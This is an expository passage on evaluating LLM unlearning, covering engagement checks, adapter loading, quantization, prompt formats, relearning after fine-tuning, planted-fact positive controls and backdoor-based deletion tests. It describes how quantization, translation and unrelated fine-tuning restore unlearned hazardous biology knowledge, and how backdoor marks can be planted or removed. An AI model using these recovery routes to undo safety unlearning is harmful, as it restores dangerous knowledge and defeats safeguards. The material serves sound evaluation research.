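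Such failures are still evidence about the procedure as it was applied, whether or not it engaged. They show that this way of finding a refusal direction did not work on five of the six checkpoints, which is useful to anyone who plans to try it. Similarly, the first row of Gemma's table shows that five steps of NPO at that learning rate hardly ever change the model's answers.

A null result can support a claim about the *target* only if the intervention engaged. Examples of such claims are that refusal does not explain a low biology score, or that Gemma doesn't use the reasoning it writes. The same distinction applies to medical trials. If patients do no better after doctors prescribe a drug, prescribing it did not help them, but the drug might still work for people who take it, since perhaps few of these patients did.

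In the invented example, with even odds on $D$ and $e=0.3$, the null lowers both the probability that B depends on K, from 0.50 to 0.42, and the probability that the intervention engaged, from 0.30 to 0.19. The researcher has therefore also learned that her procedure probably failed. A sentence such as "unlearning K had no effect on B" is ambiguous, because a reader can take it as a report on the training run or as a finding about how the model works.

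### Why a large effect is not its own check

An engagement check is still needed when the main outcome changes a great deal, because something other than a change in the target may have caused it. Gemma's answers changed most at the learning rate that did the most general damage, and ordinary training can also shift a model's answers. Zhao and colleagues did no training at all, but when they prevented the original models from writing words connected with an algorithm's name, success on the programming problems dropped by 19–39%, although all the knowledge was still in the weights.

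A change in B is therefore weaker evidence of engagement when B often changes for other reasons. In the invented example, B changes for other reasons 10% of the time, and observing a change raises the probability that the intervention engaged from 0.30 to 0.68. If other causes changed B 40% of the time, the probability would rise only to 0.41.

When Tutek and colleagues unlearned a sentence, the answer to the question it came from changed in 8% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Answers to unrelated questions changed only 0.5% to 5.2% of the time. This comparison slightly overstates the difference, because the figures for unrelated questions average over all five training steps, including the early, mild ones. Even so, general damage can hardly explain most of the changed answers.

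Their score for whole pieces of reasoning is less secure, because one changed answer among about eight attempts is enough for a piece to count as faithful. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of changing the answer by accident, about 22% of the pieces would count as faithful by accident. Their finding that efficacy and faithfulness rise together (a correlation of 0.935) also calls for caution. They interpret it as a sign that the reasoning is generally faithful, but stronger unlearning also does more damage, so some correlation would appear even if the models never used their written reasoning.

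Relying on the main outcome alone also makes it impossible to refute the hypothesis that B depends on K. If the researcher treated a change in B as proof that the unlearning engaged, and a null result as proof that it did not, she would discard every unfavourable run as a failure. A separate measure of engagement prevents this because she can decide whether a run engaged before she looks at B.

*Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows how convincing a large effect can be. The researchers trained models on documents about invented characters with two habits each. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After this training, the models barely showed either habit. But when the researchers then trained them on the science style alone, the models also began to discourage friendships. Across three characters and two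 models, training on one habit in this second stage made the other appear in 23% to 93% of responses. When the researchers used NPO to unlearn the other habit before the second stage, it did not appear at all, while the trained habit still did.

The trained habit survived, so the model was probably not wrecked. But the second habit already stood at 0% before NPO, so testing for it straight afterwards could not have shown a fall. The comparison models also went directly from one stage to the next, with no extra training in between. Further training of any kind might have weakened the link between the two habits, which was sensitive to what the models learned. When Hahm and colleagues trained a similar habit in place of the documented one, such as a liking for eagles instead of owls, the second habit appeared in at most 10% of responses. A fall from as much as 93% to zero makes engagement likely,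 but showing how much of the fall came from unlearning that habit would require a sham update in place of the NPO stage.

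## Why the check must be made on the model that is tested

An engagement check describes one set of weights under one set of test conditions. It is easiest to run at the end of unlearning, when the model is still in memory and the forget-set questions are at hand. But the main test may come days later, in another program, after someone has compressed the model, given it new instructions or trained it further. Any of these steps can change the score on the target, and the earlier check can't show whether the score has changed.

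### Loading the right weights

The simplest mistake is to test the wrong weights. Many experimenters unlearn with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ alone and trains two much smaller matrices, $A$ and $B$. The model then uses

$$W = W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $r$ is the number of rows in $A$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The small matrices form an *adapter*, which usually sits in a file of its own. If the test program loads only the base model, it tests the original, and the main outcome will be a null result.

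A quick way to expose this is to compute the loss on a few forget-set texts with both the original and the loaded model. If the adapter is missing, the two losses will be identical. The loaded model's loss should also match the one recorded at the end of unlearning. A mismatch can reveal subtler errors, such as a wrong $\alpha$ or an adapter added twice.

Experimenters can also *merge* an adapter, which means adding $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ to the base weights and saving the sum. Merging makes almost no difference at 16-bit precision, but it can matter a great deal at 4 bits, because a separate adapter can keep its own precision while a merged one is rounded with the base weights. Gulati and Wunder trained their adapters on 4-bit base models. Attaching one of these adapters to the 16-bit version is also risky, because it would produce a model that nobody had checked.

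A program can also load a checkpoint from the wrong point in the run. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, saved their RMU models every 50 steps and found that performance varied significantly between checkpoints, even with the same settings. They kept a checkpoint once its score on the unlearned subject was low enough. When a checkpoint is chosen for its low score, that score will tend to be low partly by luck, so it needs to be confirmed on fresh questions.

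An average over several runs doesn't show how each model behaves. In one of Gulati and Wunder's settings, the averages over three runs met the thresholds for targeted forgetting and preserved ability, but only one of the three models met both.

### Rounding the weights

*Quantization* stores each weight in fewer bits so that a model fits on cheaper hardware. The simplest method rounds every weight to the nearest of a few evenly spaced levels. For $N$ bits, the gap between levels is

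$$\Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where $\max|w|$ is the largest weight in the block. Unlearning changes a rounded weight only if it carries the weight across the boundary between two levels. If the weights lie evenly between the levels, a change of one-hundredth of the 4-bit gap crosses a boundary about once in 100 times. The 8-bit gap is 16 times smaller, so the same change crosses about 16 times in 100.

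In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how rounding a model's weights to lower precision affects unlearning. They used gradient ascent and NPO, alone or with one of two terms that protect the retain set, to make models unlearn BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. They then rounded the weights without any more training. With a protective term, the models retained on average 21% of the target knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference, and two more complex 4-bit methods did no better than simple rounding.

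Some of their results on the news articles show why the comparison model matters. *Verbatim recall* scores, from 0 to 100, how much the model's continuation of an article overlaps with the actual text. *Retained knowledge* is a similar score for answers about the retain set.

| Model | Verbatim recall, full precision | Verbatim recall, 4-bit | Retained knowledge, full precision | Retained knowledge, 4-bit |
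|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 34.2 | 55.2 | 48.2 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 18.5 | 55.0 | 46.5 |
| Gradient ascent, protected | 14.1 | 33.8 | 23.1 | 45.8 |
| NPO, protected | 16.6 | 34.1 | 33.3 | 48.8 |

When all three models are rounded to 4 bits, the two unlearned models recall the articles almost exactly as well as the original. Someone who compared their score of 34 with the full-precision original's 58 would credit unlearning with a drop that rounding caused. Rounding did not improve the retrained reference's recall, so rounding alone doesn't create recall. Retained knowledge also recovered, which suggests that rounding undid much of the unlearning update, including the damage to that knowledge.

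*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports 13% at full precision and 54% at 4 bits for the news articles. These percentages match verbatim recall divided by the full-precision original model's recall. Dividing the 4-bit scores by the original model's 4-bit score instead raises the 54% to about 92%. The paper's baseline scores are identical to those of Zhang and colleagues, so it is not an independent replication.

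The two groups also explain the effect differently. Zhang and colleagues argue that rounding maps most weights of the original and unlearned models to the same values. Wang and colleagues emphasise how sensitive the forgetting is to any small disturbance. If rounding changes the weights by $\Delta W$, the unlearning loss becomes approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(W+\Delta W)\approx\mathcal{L}(W)+g^\top\Delta W+\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta W^\top H\,\Delta W,$$

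where $g$ is the slope of the loss and $H$ its curvature. They found much sharper curvature for the forget set than for the retain set, so the same rounding could undo the forgetting while leaving other abilities mostly intact.

*DurableUn* (2026) found that pattern in tests of seven methods, with the rounding applied to the adapters' own weights. No forgotten content returned at 8 bits. At 4 bits, it returned for the methods that had forgotten it, while accuracy on the retain set barely changed. One method had never unlearned the target, so its high 4-bit score was not a recovery.

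An informal replication on TOFU used a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and measured the average probability of the correct answers. The probability was 0.992 for the original model and 0.104 for a retrained reference. After gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, it was 0.028 at full precision, 0.033 at 8 bits and 0.672 at 4 bits. For the SimNPO model, whose weights had changed about twice as much, it rose only from 0.088 to 0.210. Setting the smallest 20% of weights to zero, another form of compression, brought the gradient-ascent model back to 0.979.

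Not every unlearned model reverts when it is rounded to 4 bits. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, ran the same six methods as Zhang and colleagues and describe the same failure, but most of their forget-set scores stayed level or fell at 4 bits. With protected NPO, for example, verbatim recall of Harry Potter fell from 51.4 to 38.7, while the original model's fell only from 99.7 to 94.8. On the news articles, some methods had hardly lowered recall, so rounding had little to undo. When they trained adapters at higher learning rates and merged them before rounding, the NPO model's recall of Harry Potter was 16.8 at full precision and 17.0 at 4 bits.

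*KUDA* (2026) reports another method whose forgetting survived at 8 and 4 bits, with some loss of general ability at 4 bits. The choice between two 16-bit formats may matter much less, since *Decouple to Forget* (2026) measured a forgetting rate of 0.88 to 0.89 for its own method in both.

A lower score after rounding may reflect general damage rather than better forgetting. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) rescored 150 unlearned models at 4 bits, and many of them scored lower on some measures, including word overlap with reference answers.

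After any change of precision, a quick check is to score the forget set on both the rounded unlearned model and the original model rounded in the same way. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) offers a check that needs no questions: the share of edited weights whose rounded values differ before and after unlearning. A share near zero means the two rounded models may be almost the same, but a high share doesn't establish engagement.

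*OpenUnlearning* (2025) treats quantization as a stress test best kept for final audits before deployment. That is reasonable if the main test runs at full precision, but if it runs at 4 bits, a 4-bit check is part of the measurement.

### Prompts, formats and sampling

An unlearning run may train on plain passages while the main test puts each question inside a chat. The chat can include a *system prompt*, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation, and a *chat template*, which is the set of markers that separate speakers' turns. The text before a question affects how the model processes it, so the unlearning may work less well in the chat, or the model may refuse more often. Doshi and Stickland removed the subject's name from the line introducing their multiple-choice questions because the name made models more likely to refuse.

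They also tried rephrasing the questions, translating them, or placing five solved questions on another subject before them. After an unlearning method based on gradient ascent, Llama-3-8B answered only 3.0% of the WMDP biology questions correctly in English, but 37.4% in Hindi. Most of this twelvefold increase reflects how often the model answered, rather than recovered knowledge. Of the questions it answered, it got 59.4% right in English and 48.6% in Hindi, which implies that it answered about 5% of the questions in English and 77% in Hindi. The English score therefore mostly measured failure to answer, and is weak evidence of what the model would do in a test where it answers freely.

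A quick check is to run some forget-set questions through the code that builds the main test's prompts, with the same system prompt and template, and record both the share the model answers and the share it gets right. The questions should have the same format as the main test. If that test asks for computer programs, the check should ask for a few short programs that require the target knowledge. The original model should be given the same questions, because a drop in its score would show that the new prompt or format is itself harder.

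Sampling settings can hide knowledge too. At *temperature* zero, a model always gives its most probable next token, while at temperature 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose that the model gives a one-token right answer a probability of 0.3 and a refusal 0.6. A check at temperature zero never finds the right answer. At temperature 1 it appears in 30% of attempts, and an experiment that accepts the best of ten attempts finds it with probability

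$$1-0.7^{10}\approx 0.97.$$

The check should use the same temperature and number of attempts as the main test. Measuring the probability of the right answer directly is even quicker and would expose the problem without any sampling.

### Training after unlearning

Some experiments, including Hahm and colleagues', train the model between unlearning and the main test. Even training that is unrelated to the target can bring it back.

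The informal study of refusal in six unlearned Llama-3-8B-Instruct checkpoints also fine-tuned each one on GSM8K, which contains school-level maths word problems. It measured accuracy before and after this fine-tuning on the WMDP biology questions and on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. The original model scored 73.2% on biology. In the table, GradDiff is gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, IDK-AP trains the model to say it doesn't know, and ILU marks variants designed to withstand later training.

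| Unlearning method | Biology before | Biology after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 40.4% | 47.3% | 41.1% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 54.7% | 57.1% |

After the maths training, the model unlearned with RMU regained 92% of what it had lost on the biology questions. School maths can't teach a model virology, and the model's MMLU score fell slightly, so the gain did not come from a general improvement. The knowledge must have survived in the weights. An engagement check before the maths training would have found a large effect. But if a test run after the training had given a null result, that result would have come from a model that could answer the biology questions almost as well as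 the original.

Before the maths training, the GradDiff model was at chance on both MMLU and biology, and both scores then rose by nearly 30 points. Global damage probably caused the low biology score, so the gain doesn't show that the model recovered knowledge that unlearning had selectively removed.

The smaller gains are also uncertain. IDK-AP gained only 5.2 points, and NPO-ILU produced incoherent text, so its higher score may only reflect a change in which option it tended to pick. A reviewer who knew which model had produced each answer read a small sample of written answers and found that correct choices often came without sound reasoning. The study used a single training dataset, and training on other unrelated material might have restored more or less.

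Doshi and Stickland had found something similar with general web text. After 1,000 steps of training on it, their RMU version of Zephyr-7B's score on the WMDP biology questions rose from 14.6% to 65.7%, close to the original model's 66.3%. Web text can contain biology, so the maths experiment is better evidence that the knowledge was never removed, but the web-text experiment is closer to a developer's routine update. Gulati and Wunder found that even a retrained reference can drift after such an update.

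The quick check is to repeat the forget-set questions after the new training, along with a general test such as MMLU to distinguish the return of the target knowledge from a general recovery in performance. Keeping a result from before the new training helps show when the target knowledge came back.

### Editing after unlearning

A later edit can have the same effect. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, Schessl (2026) studied a method that calculates a weight change intended to remove one concept, without a training run. He removed three facts in turn from each of three small models, first that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, then a fact about the Colosseum and one about insulin. He recalculated each edit on the model produced by the previous edits. After each removal, he measured the loss on a fill-in question about the Eiffel Tower.

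In Qwen2-0.5B, the loss on the Eiffel Tower fact rose from 0.05 nats before any edit to 8.91 after that fact was removed. It then fell to 5.21 after the Colosseum fact was removed and to 4.85 after the insulin fact was removed. In Qwen3-0.6B, the loss fell from 13.20 after the first removal to 9.88 after the last, although it rose in between. TinyLlama's loss on the fact was already high before any edit and changed by only about 0.3 nats.

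The return was only partial. A loss of 8.91 nats corresponds to a probability of about 0.01% per token, and 4.85 nats to about 0.8%, compared with 95% before any edit. The right answer had become much more likely, but the model would still rarely have given it. The edits also did broad damage to this model, and the experiment was not repeated with different random choices, so some of the fall in loss may be a side effect of that damage. Still, the loss of 8.91 from the first check would have been badly out of date by the time the final model was tested.

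Edits can also change knowledge that the experimenter wants to keep. Schessl removed knowledge of the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre from Qwen3-0.6B, in both orders. The loss on the Colosseum, which neither edit targeted, ended at 0.85 nats in one order and 6.50 nats in the other. A quick check after each edit is therefore to score every target removed so far and some facts that should have survived. Schessl likewise recommends verifying an erasure again after every later edit.

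### When to measure

Evaluators should measure the target on the checkpoint being tested, in the same session and format as the main outcome, and again after any later change.

"The same session" means the program loads the model once and runs both tests on it. A missing adapter or an unexpected change in precision then affects both the check and the main outcome. The check questions should go in separate conversations, so that they don't give the model information it could use in the main test.

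The check can be short. With 100 questions, the standard error of an accuracy score is at most 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect the loss of a 40-point effect like RMU's. Smaller effects need more questions or a finer measure, such as the probability of the right answer. The comparison model, ideally one given a sham update, must take the same test at the same precision and with the same prompts. If it also receives any later training or editing that the unlearned model receives, the difference between their scores still measures engagement at the end of the experiment.

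## Positive controls for the procedure: targets known to be erasable

When a check on the right checkpoint finds no change in the target, the procedure may be too weak to remove anything at these settings, or it may work in general but fail on this target. A *positive control*, which is a case where the experimenter already knows the correct result is a change, helps distinguish these explanations. For an unlearning run, the control is a *known-erasable target*, meaning knowledge that the same kind of procedure has removed before.

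### Where the idea comes from

Drug trials have the same problem. Suppose a new antidepressant does no better than a placebo. The drug may be useless, or the trial may have been unable to detect the effect of any antidepressant, perhaps because the patients were only mildly ill. ICH E10, an international guideline on control groups that drug regulators adopted in 2000, calls a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one *assay sensitivity*. Researchers can test for it by giving a third group of patients a drug known to work. If that drug beats the placebo and the new one doesn't, the result counts against the new drug. If neither does, the trial lacked assay sensitivity, and nobody can conclude much about the new drug.

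Gene-silencing experiments are closer to unlearning, because they also remove something to see what depended on it. A biologist treats cells with short RNA molecules that suppress one gene, then looks for a change. In another dish, she suppresses a gene that the cells need to divide. If those cells keep multiplying, the RNA probably never got into them, and she can learn very little from a null result for the gene she cares about.

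The unlearning version is to run the same pipeline on a target that it is known to remove.

### Building the control

A *planted fact* is an invented fact that experimenters train into a model, so they know when and how the model learned it. The best-known collection is in *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which has 200 fictitious authors. GPT-4 wrote their profiles, and each has 20 questions and answers, so forgetting 1% of the authors means forgetting two authors and 40 answers.

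A control made from such facts takes four steps:

1. Ask the original model about the facts. It should do no better than guessing.
2. Train the model on them and ask again, to confirm that it learned them.
3. Unlearn them with the settings used for the real target, and give another copy of the planted model a sham update.
4. Test both copies on phrasings that appeared in neither the planting nor the unlearning.

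Suppose a test has 50 questions, one for each planted fact, with four options per question. The original model gets 12 right, which is about chance. It gets 48 right after planting, 46 after the sham update and 14 after unlearning. The procedure removed 32 more correct answers than further training alone, so the control worked.

Yagnik, Gaur and colleagues (2026) include the second step in *MAAT*. They train facts into two small models through an adapter and, before any unlearning, measure how much the models' answers overlap with the right ones. The overlap was between 0.78 and 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model and the set of facts. Without this check, a fact that the model never learned would later count as forgotten, because their forgetting score gives credit for any answer that lacks the right one. But many of their facts concern real people, such as the Indian nationalist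 Bal Gangadhar Tilak, and a model may have known some of them before training. Using invented facts would avoid that problem, and the first step would detect it.

Their results also show why the third step includes a sham update. On Llama-3.2-3B, their full unlearning method reached a forgetting score of 77.4%. Training on the retain set alone, with no attempt to forget anything, reached the same score. This was not a mild sham update, since it also damaged the facts it was supposed to preserve. Still, it shows that a model can reach a forgetting score of 77.4% on planted facts without an unlearning method.

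For the fourth step, evaluators can use the paraphrased TOFU questions described in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025). Unseen test items matter even more for models that handle images. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* found that the gap between forgetting on training examples and forgetting on new ones was much larger when the concept appeared in a picture than in text. For example, a model can stop recognising particular photographs of Tokyo Tower and still recognise the tower in others.

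The planted facts can go into the same unlearning run as the real target or into a separate one. Using the same run tests the exact checkpoint the experiment uses, but the planted facts take up part of the forget set, so the real target gets a smaller share of the training. A separate run doesn't affect the main experiment, but it can't reveal a fault that affected only the main run, such as a missing adapter.

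A planted fact is not necessarily erasable. Maini and colleagues tested several existing unlearning methods on facts about invented authors and found that none unlearned them effectively. They wanted a model that behaved as if it had never seen the data, so some of the methods may have engaged without meeting that standard. But before calling her planted facts known-erasable, an experimenter needs a pilot run in which the procedure removes them. She should then use a fresh batch for the control, or she will have tuned the procedure to the facts meant to test it.

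### A planted mark and a formal test

A planted target can also let an outsider check whether a company has deleted her data. *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) presents such a test for classifiers of images and news articles. Before handing over her images, the user alters some of them by setting four randomly chosen pixels to a fixed value, and gives all the altered images one label of her choice. A model trained on them learns to give that label to any image with those four pixels set to that value. This hidden trigger is called a *backdoor*, and a model that was never trained on her data should not respond to it.

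After asking for deletion, she sends the model $n$ new images with the mark and counts how many get her label. The null hypothesis $H_0$ is that the company deleted her data, and the alternative $H_1$ is that it did not. Let $q$ be the probability that a marked image gets her label if $H_0$ is true, and $p$ the higher probability if $H_1$ is true. She accuses the company if the count exceeds a threshold $t$. The test can then go wrong in two ways:

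$$\alpha=\sum_{k=t+1}^{n}\binom{n}{k}q^k(1-q)^{n-k},\qquad \beta=\sum_{k=0}^{t}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the probability of accusing a company that did delete the data, and $\beta$ is the probability of missing one that did not. Sommer and colleagues give an example with $n=5$, $q=0.1$ and $p=0.8$. If the user accuses the company after three or more hits, $\alpha$ is 0.9% and $\beta$ is 5.8%.

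More queries reduce both errors quickly. In their experiment with handwritten characters, 5% of users marked half of their images, $p$ was 95.6%, and $q$ was 11.0%. With 30 queries and a tolerance of one false accusation in 1,000, the threshold is nine hits and $\beta$ is about $3\times10^{-22}$. For news articles, where the mark was four words near the end of the text, $q$ was higher, at 26.5%, but $\beta$ was still below one in a billion.

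The user has to measure $p$ herself, as in the second step above, by querying the model soon after it has trained on her data. If the mark works no better than chance, either it failed or the company never used her data, and a low count after the deletion request would not be evidence of deletion. She can estimate $q$ by trying a different random mark that she never submitted. Sommer and colleagues recommend measuring both close to the deletion request, since later training can overwrite the mark.

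The test's null hypothesis is that the company is honest, so a low count is only consistent with deletion. Whether it is also positive evidence that unlearning took effect depends on $\beta$, the probability that the test would miss an intact mark. If $\beta$ is tiny, a low count is strong evidence that the mark is gone.

It is weaker evidence that the rest of the data is gone. In most of these experiments, the "deleted" users' data was never used in training, so $q$ describes a retrained reference rather than a model after approximate unlearning. A company can also attack the mark. When Sommer and colleagues applied a defence designed to remove backdoors, without deleting any data, $p$ on the handwritten characters fell from 95.6% to 66.6%. That was still high enough for the test to work ($\beta$ was about one in 20,000), but an unlearning method trained directly on marked examples might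 remove the mark completely and leave everything else the model learned from the user.

### Reading the control beside the real target

Removing a planted fact, like removing the mark, is at most indirect evidence about anything else, so the control has to be read together with a direct check on the real target. In the table, "changed" means changed beyond the effect of a sham update.

| | Real target changed | Real target did not change |
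|---|---|---|
| **Control erased** | The procedure works at these settings and engaged the target. If general abilities survived, the main outcome can be interpreted, even if it is null. | The procedure can work, but it did not engage this target. A null main outcome is no evidence about what depends on the target. |
| **Control not erased** | The target engaged, but something needs explaining. The control may be harder to erase than the target or badly tested, or general damage may have lowered the target's score. | The run probably failed as a whole, through a bug or settings that were too weak. It supports no conclusion about the target. |

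The direct check, shown in the columns, determines whether the main outcome can be interpreted. The control is most useful in the right-hand column, where the target wasn't erased, because it helps the experimenter decide what to fix. If the control was erased, she can look for a problem specific to the target, such as training texts that don't cover it. If the control wasn't erased either, she can start by checking the code and the learning rate.

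A successful control does not remove the need to check the real target directly. Peleg and colleagues made one model unlearn several real topics, including the Challenger space shuttle disaster and the Salem witch trials. Before unlearning, the model knew every tested fact about these two topics. After GradDiff (gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set), it knew none of the facts about Challenger but still knew 76% of those about Salem. After NPO, the figures were 20% and 80%. If Challenger had been the control and Salem the real target, the control would have looked like a clear success even though the model still knew most of the facts about Salem.

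*Reverse questions*, which state a fact and ask which event it belongs to, detected almost all of the surviving Salem facts. On other questions, Salem and Challenger had similar results. It would also have been hard to predict which topic would persist, because Peleg and colleagues had picked Salem as an isolated episode that a model could forget with few side effects, and Challenger as the one that was hard to separate from its surroundings.

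### Are planted facts too easy?

The main objection to planted controls is that an invented fact added by recent fine-tuning may be much easier to erase than something that appeared many times during *pretraining*, the long first stage of training on general text. If so, settings that completely erase the control could be far too weak for the real target.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the best-known evidence for this. They count a fact as removed only if the final weights would have been no different had the answer been different. Formally, if $Y$ is the answer and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, the mutual information $I(U(\theta);Y)$ must be zero. They can't measure this directly, so they try to bring the facts back:

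1. Collect facts that can't be guessed from one another, and split them at random into two groups, $T$ and $V$.
2. Unlearn both groups.
3. Retrain the model on $T$ only.
4. Test it on $V$.

Retraining on $T$ can only undo a general habit of withholding answers like those in $V$, not teach the model the answers themselves. Any improvement on $V$ therefore suggests that the facts were still in the weights.

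They ran this mainly on Llama-3-8B, with 628 facts in $T$ and 157 in $V$. Three of their four datasets tested knowledge from pretraining, namely the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and WMDP questions with near-duplicates removed. The fourth tested planted facts, which paired random names with random birth years. The unlearning methods were RMU, GradDiff and training on wrong answers. The researchers kept the loss of other abilities to 5% or less.

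Their measure, the *recovery rate*, is the unlearned model's accuracy on $V$ after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, it was at least 88% with every method. For the planted birthdays, it was below 35% with two of the methods but still high with RMU.

Guessing alone produces a recovery rate well above zero. The questions have four options, so a model that knew nothing would score about 25%, which is a recovery rate of about 31% if the original model scored 80%. When Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, its best score was 31.2%. If their original model scored close to 100% on the birthdays, a recovery rate below 35% is close to what we would expect if unlearning had removed them completely.

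The first version of the paper reported the opposite result for the birthdays. The dataset mistakenly listed some names more than once with different years, and retraining seemed to recover the facts. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers removed them, and most of the recovery disappeared for the two methods other than RMU. The results for knowledge from pretraining did not change. An error in a planted dataset can reverse the conclusion, so the control needs checking too.

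A further experiment suggests that retraining can bring back random birthdays that are still in the weights, even though they have nothing in common that would carry over from one group to the other. Deeb and Roger planted birthdays by training only the first half of the model's layers, then unlearned them by training only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the weights. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%. The method can therefore detect hidden birthdays, at least when they are hidden in this artificial way.

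Their result is mostly about removal. RMU and GradDiff also lowered accuracy on the pretrained facts, so unlearning had engaged there, and the difference appeared only after retraining. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* gives more direct evidence about engagement, because it found that pretrained knowledge was forgotten more slowly. It compared real faces with invented people and real landmarks with fictitious ones, applying NPO to each with identical settings. In both models tested, the planted knowledge collapsed within the first pass through the data. A short run could therefore erase the control before it had much effect on the real target.

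### Why they might differ

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Another possibility is that knowledge from pretraining is more closely tied to other knowledge. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* gives a theoretical version of this. Let $\gamma$ be the amount by which the target's score has to fall. For a planted fact, the loss of other knowledge can be zero, because going back to the weights from before the planting removes the fact and nothing else. For a fact from pretraining, the paper proves that, under its assumptions, the loss is at least

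$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}>0.$$

A bound of this form follows if the target's score can fall by at most $K$ for each unit of distance the weights move. The weights must then move at least $\gamma/K$. If the score on other knowledge starts near a peak, with slope at most $\varepsilon_0$ and curvature at least $\mu$, moving that far must lower that score.

The zero for planted facts is only a possibility, since unlearning methods don't normally restore the old weights. In TOFU, restoring them wouldn't be a good solution, because it would also remove the fictitious authors that the model should remember, who were planted too.

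In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) taught an image-and-text model about 100 fictional people, then made it unlearn 50 of them. Separately, they made the original model unlearn 20 real celebrities. Unlearning the fictional people reduced the model's general ability by at most about 10%, while unlearning the celebrities reduced it by more than 90%. They suggest this is because the model had learned how each celebrity relates to other people and things. But they describe using small adapters for the fictional people and do not mention them for the celebrities, so part of the damage may have come from training more of the weights.

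All these comparisons change two things at once, because the planted facts are both invented and recent. Planting facts during pretraining separates the two. *Hubble* (2025) does this with a family of models whose pretraining data contained chosen passages a controlled number of times. Half of the passages that appeared 256 times are for unlearning, and the other half are close neighbours that the model should keep. The target for unlearning is a matching model trained without any of the passages. None of the unlearning methods tested on the 8-billion-parameter model matched it on the forget set while preserving everything else.

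This suggests that being artificial doesn't make knowledge easy to erase. It does not settle the question, because *Hubble* did not also plant the same passages by fine-tuning for comparison. The methods Maini and colleagues tried had also failed by a similar standard on fine-tuned facts. The stage of learning probably matters, but nobody has measured how much of the difference it explains.

For now, it is safest to assume that a planted control is easier to erase than a real target from pretraining, so a failed control is much more informative than a successful one. Suppose settings strong enough for the real target erase the planted facts 99% of the time, and settings too weak for the real target erase them 80% of the time. If the experimenter starts with even odds that her settings are strong enough, a successful control raises that probability only to 55%, while a failed one lowers it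 to 5%.

### Matching the control to the target

Success on a positive control is more informative when the control closely resembles the real target. The two should first match in how strongly the model holds the knowledge before unlearning. Fine-tuning can raise the probability of a planted answer to nearly 1, while a model may answer only about 65% of hazardous-biology questions correctly. To narrow this gap, the experimenter can stop the planting early or choose the parts of the real target that the model knows best. Kawakami and colleagues made the second kind of choice when they kept only 45 of 153 celebrities, those on whom their model scored well.

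It is harder to match the stage of training at which the control and the target were learned, because few experimenters can repeat pretraining. But they can add a second control made of real facts, such as an unrelated historical event that the procedure removed in a pilot run. The planted facts then test whether the pipeline works at all, and the real event tests whether it is strong enough to remove knowledge learned in pretraining.

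The location of the planted facts also matters. Yagnik and colleagues plant facts in an adapter and do all their unlearning on that same adapter, so deleting it would remove everything they planted. Deleting the adapter would not remove knowledge from pretraining, which is stored in the base weights. Merging the adapter into the base weights before unlearning makes the control fairer.

An evaluator could also plant a fact in particular weights, so that the procedure can target them. The *LACUNA* testbed (2026) fixes the storage location before the model sees the data. But knowing the location may not help much. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) planted 36 facts in known places and found that the place of storage was the better place to intervene for only 17 of them, about as many as expected by chance.

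The control should also use the same format as the main test. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, RMU lowered a model's multiple-choice accuracy on forgotten concepts from 74.9% to 4.5% when the question came with a picture, but only from 79.9% to 74.1% when the question was text alone. A control tested with pictures would have passed, though the model could still answer nearly as many text questions as before.

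Finally, the control should be about as broad as the target. Yagnik and colleagues' benchmark has equal numbers of questions beginning with who, what, when, where and why. Answers to "why" questions averaged 40 tokens, compared with 4 to 11 for the others, and many involved several steps of reasoning. On Llama-3.2-3B, gradient ascent had a forgetting score of 71% on "who" questions and 44% on "why" questions. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) likewise reports that a single fact is hard to unlearn when the model learned it as part of a longer passage. For an experiment that removes Dijkstra's algorithm, an invented procedure planted through descriptions, worked examples and code would therefore be a better control than a list of birthdays.

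### When the set-up is at fault

Even a well-matched control can fail for reasons unrelated to the unlearning method. Peleg and colleagues show how much the training data alone can matter. For each topic, they list 25 facts and write three kinds of question about each. A *direct* question names the topic and asks for the fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart. A *reverse* question gives the 73 seconds and asks for the shuttle. An *indirect* question names neither the shuttle nor the time and asks about the disaster of January 1986. They write 15 versions of each kind and count a fact as forgotten only if none of the 45 questions elicits it.

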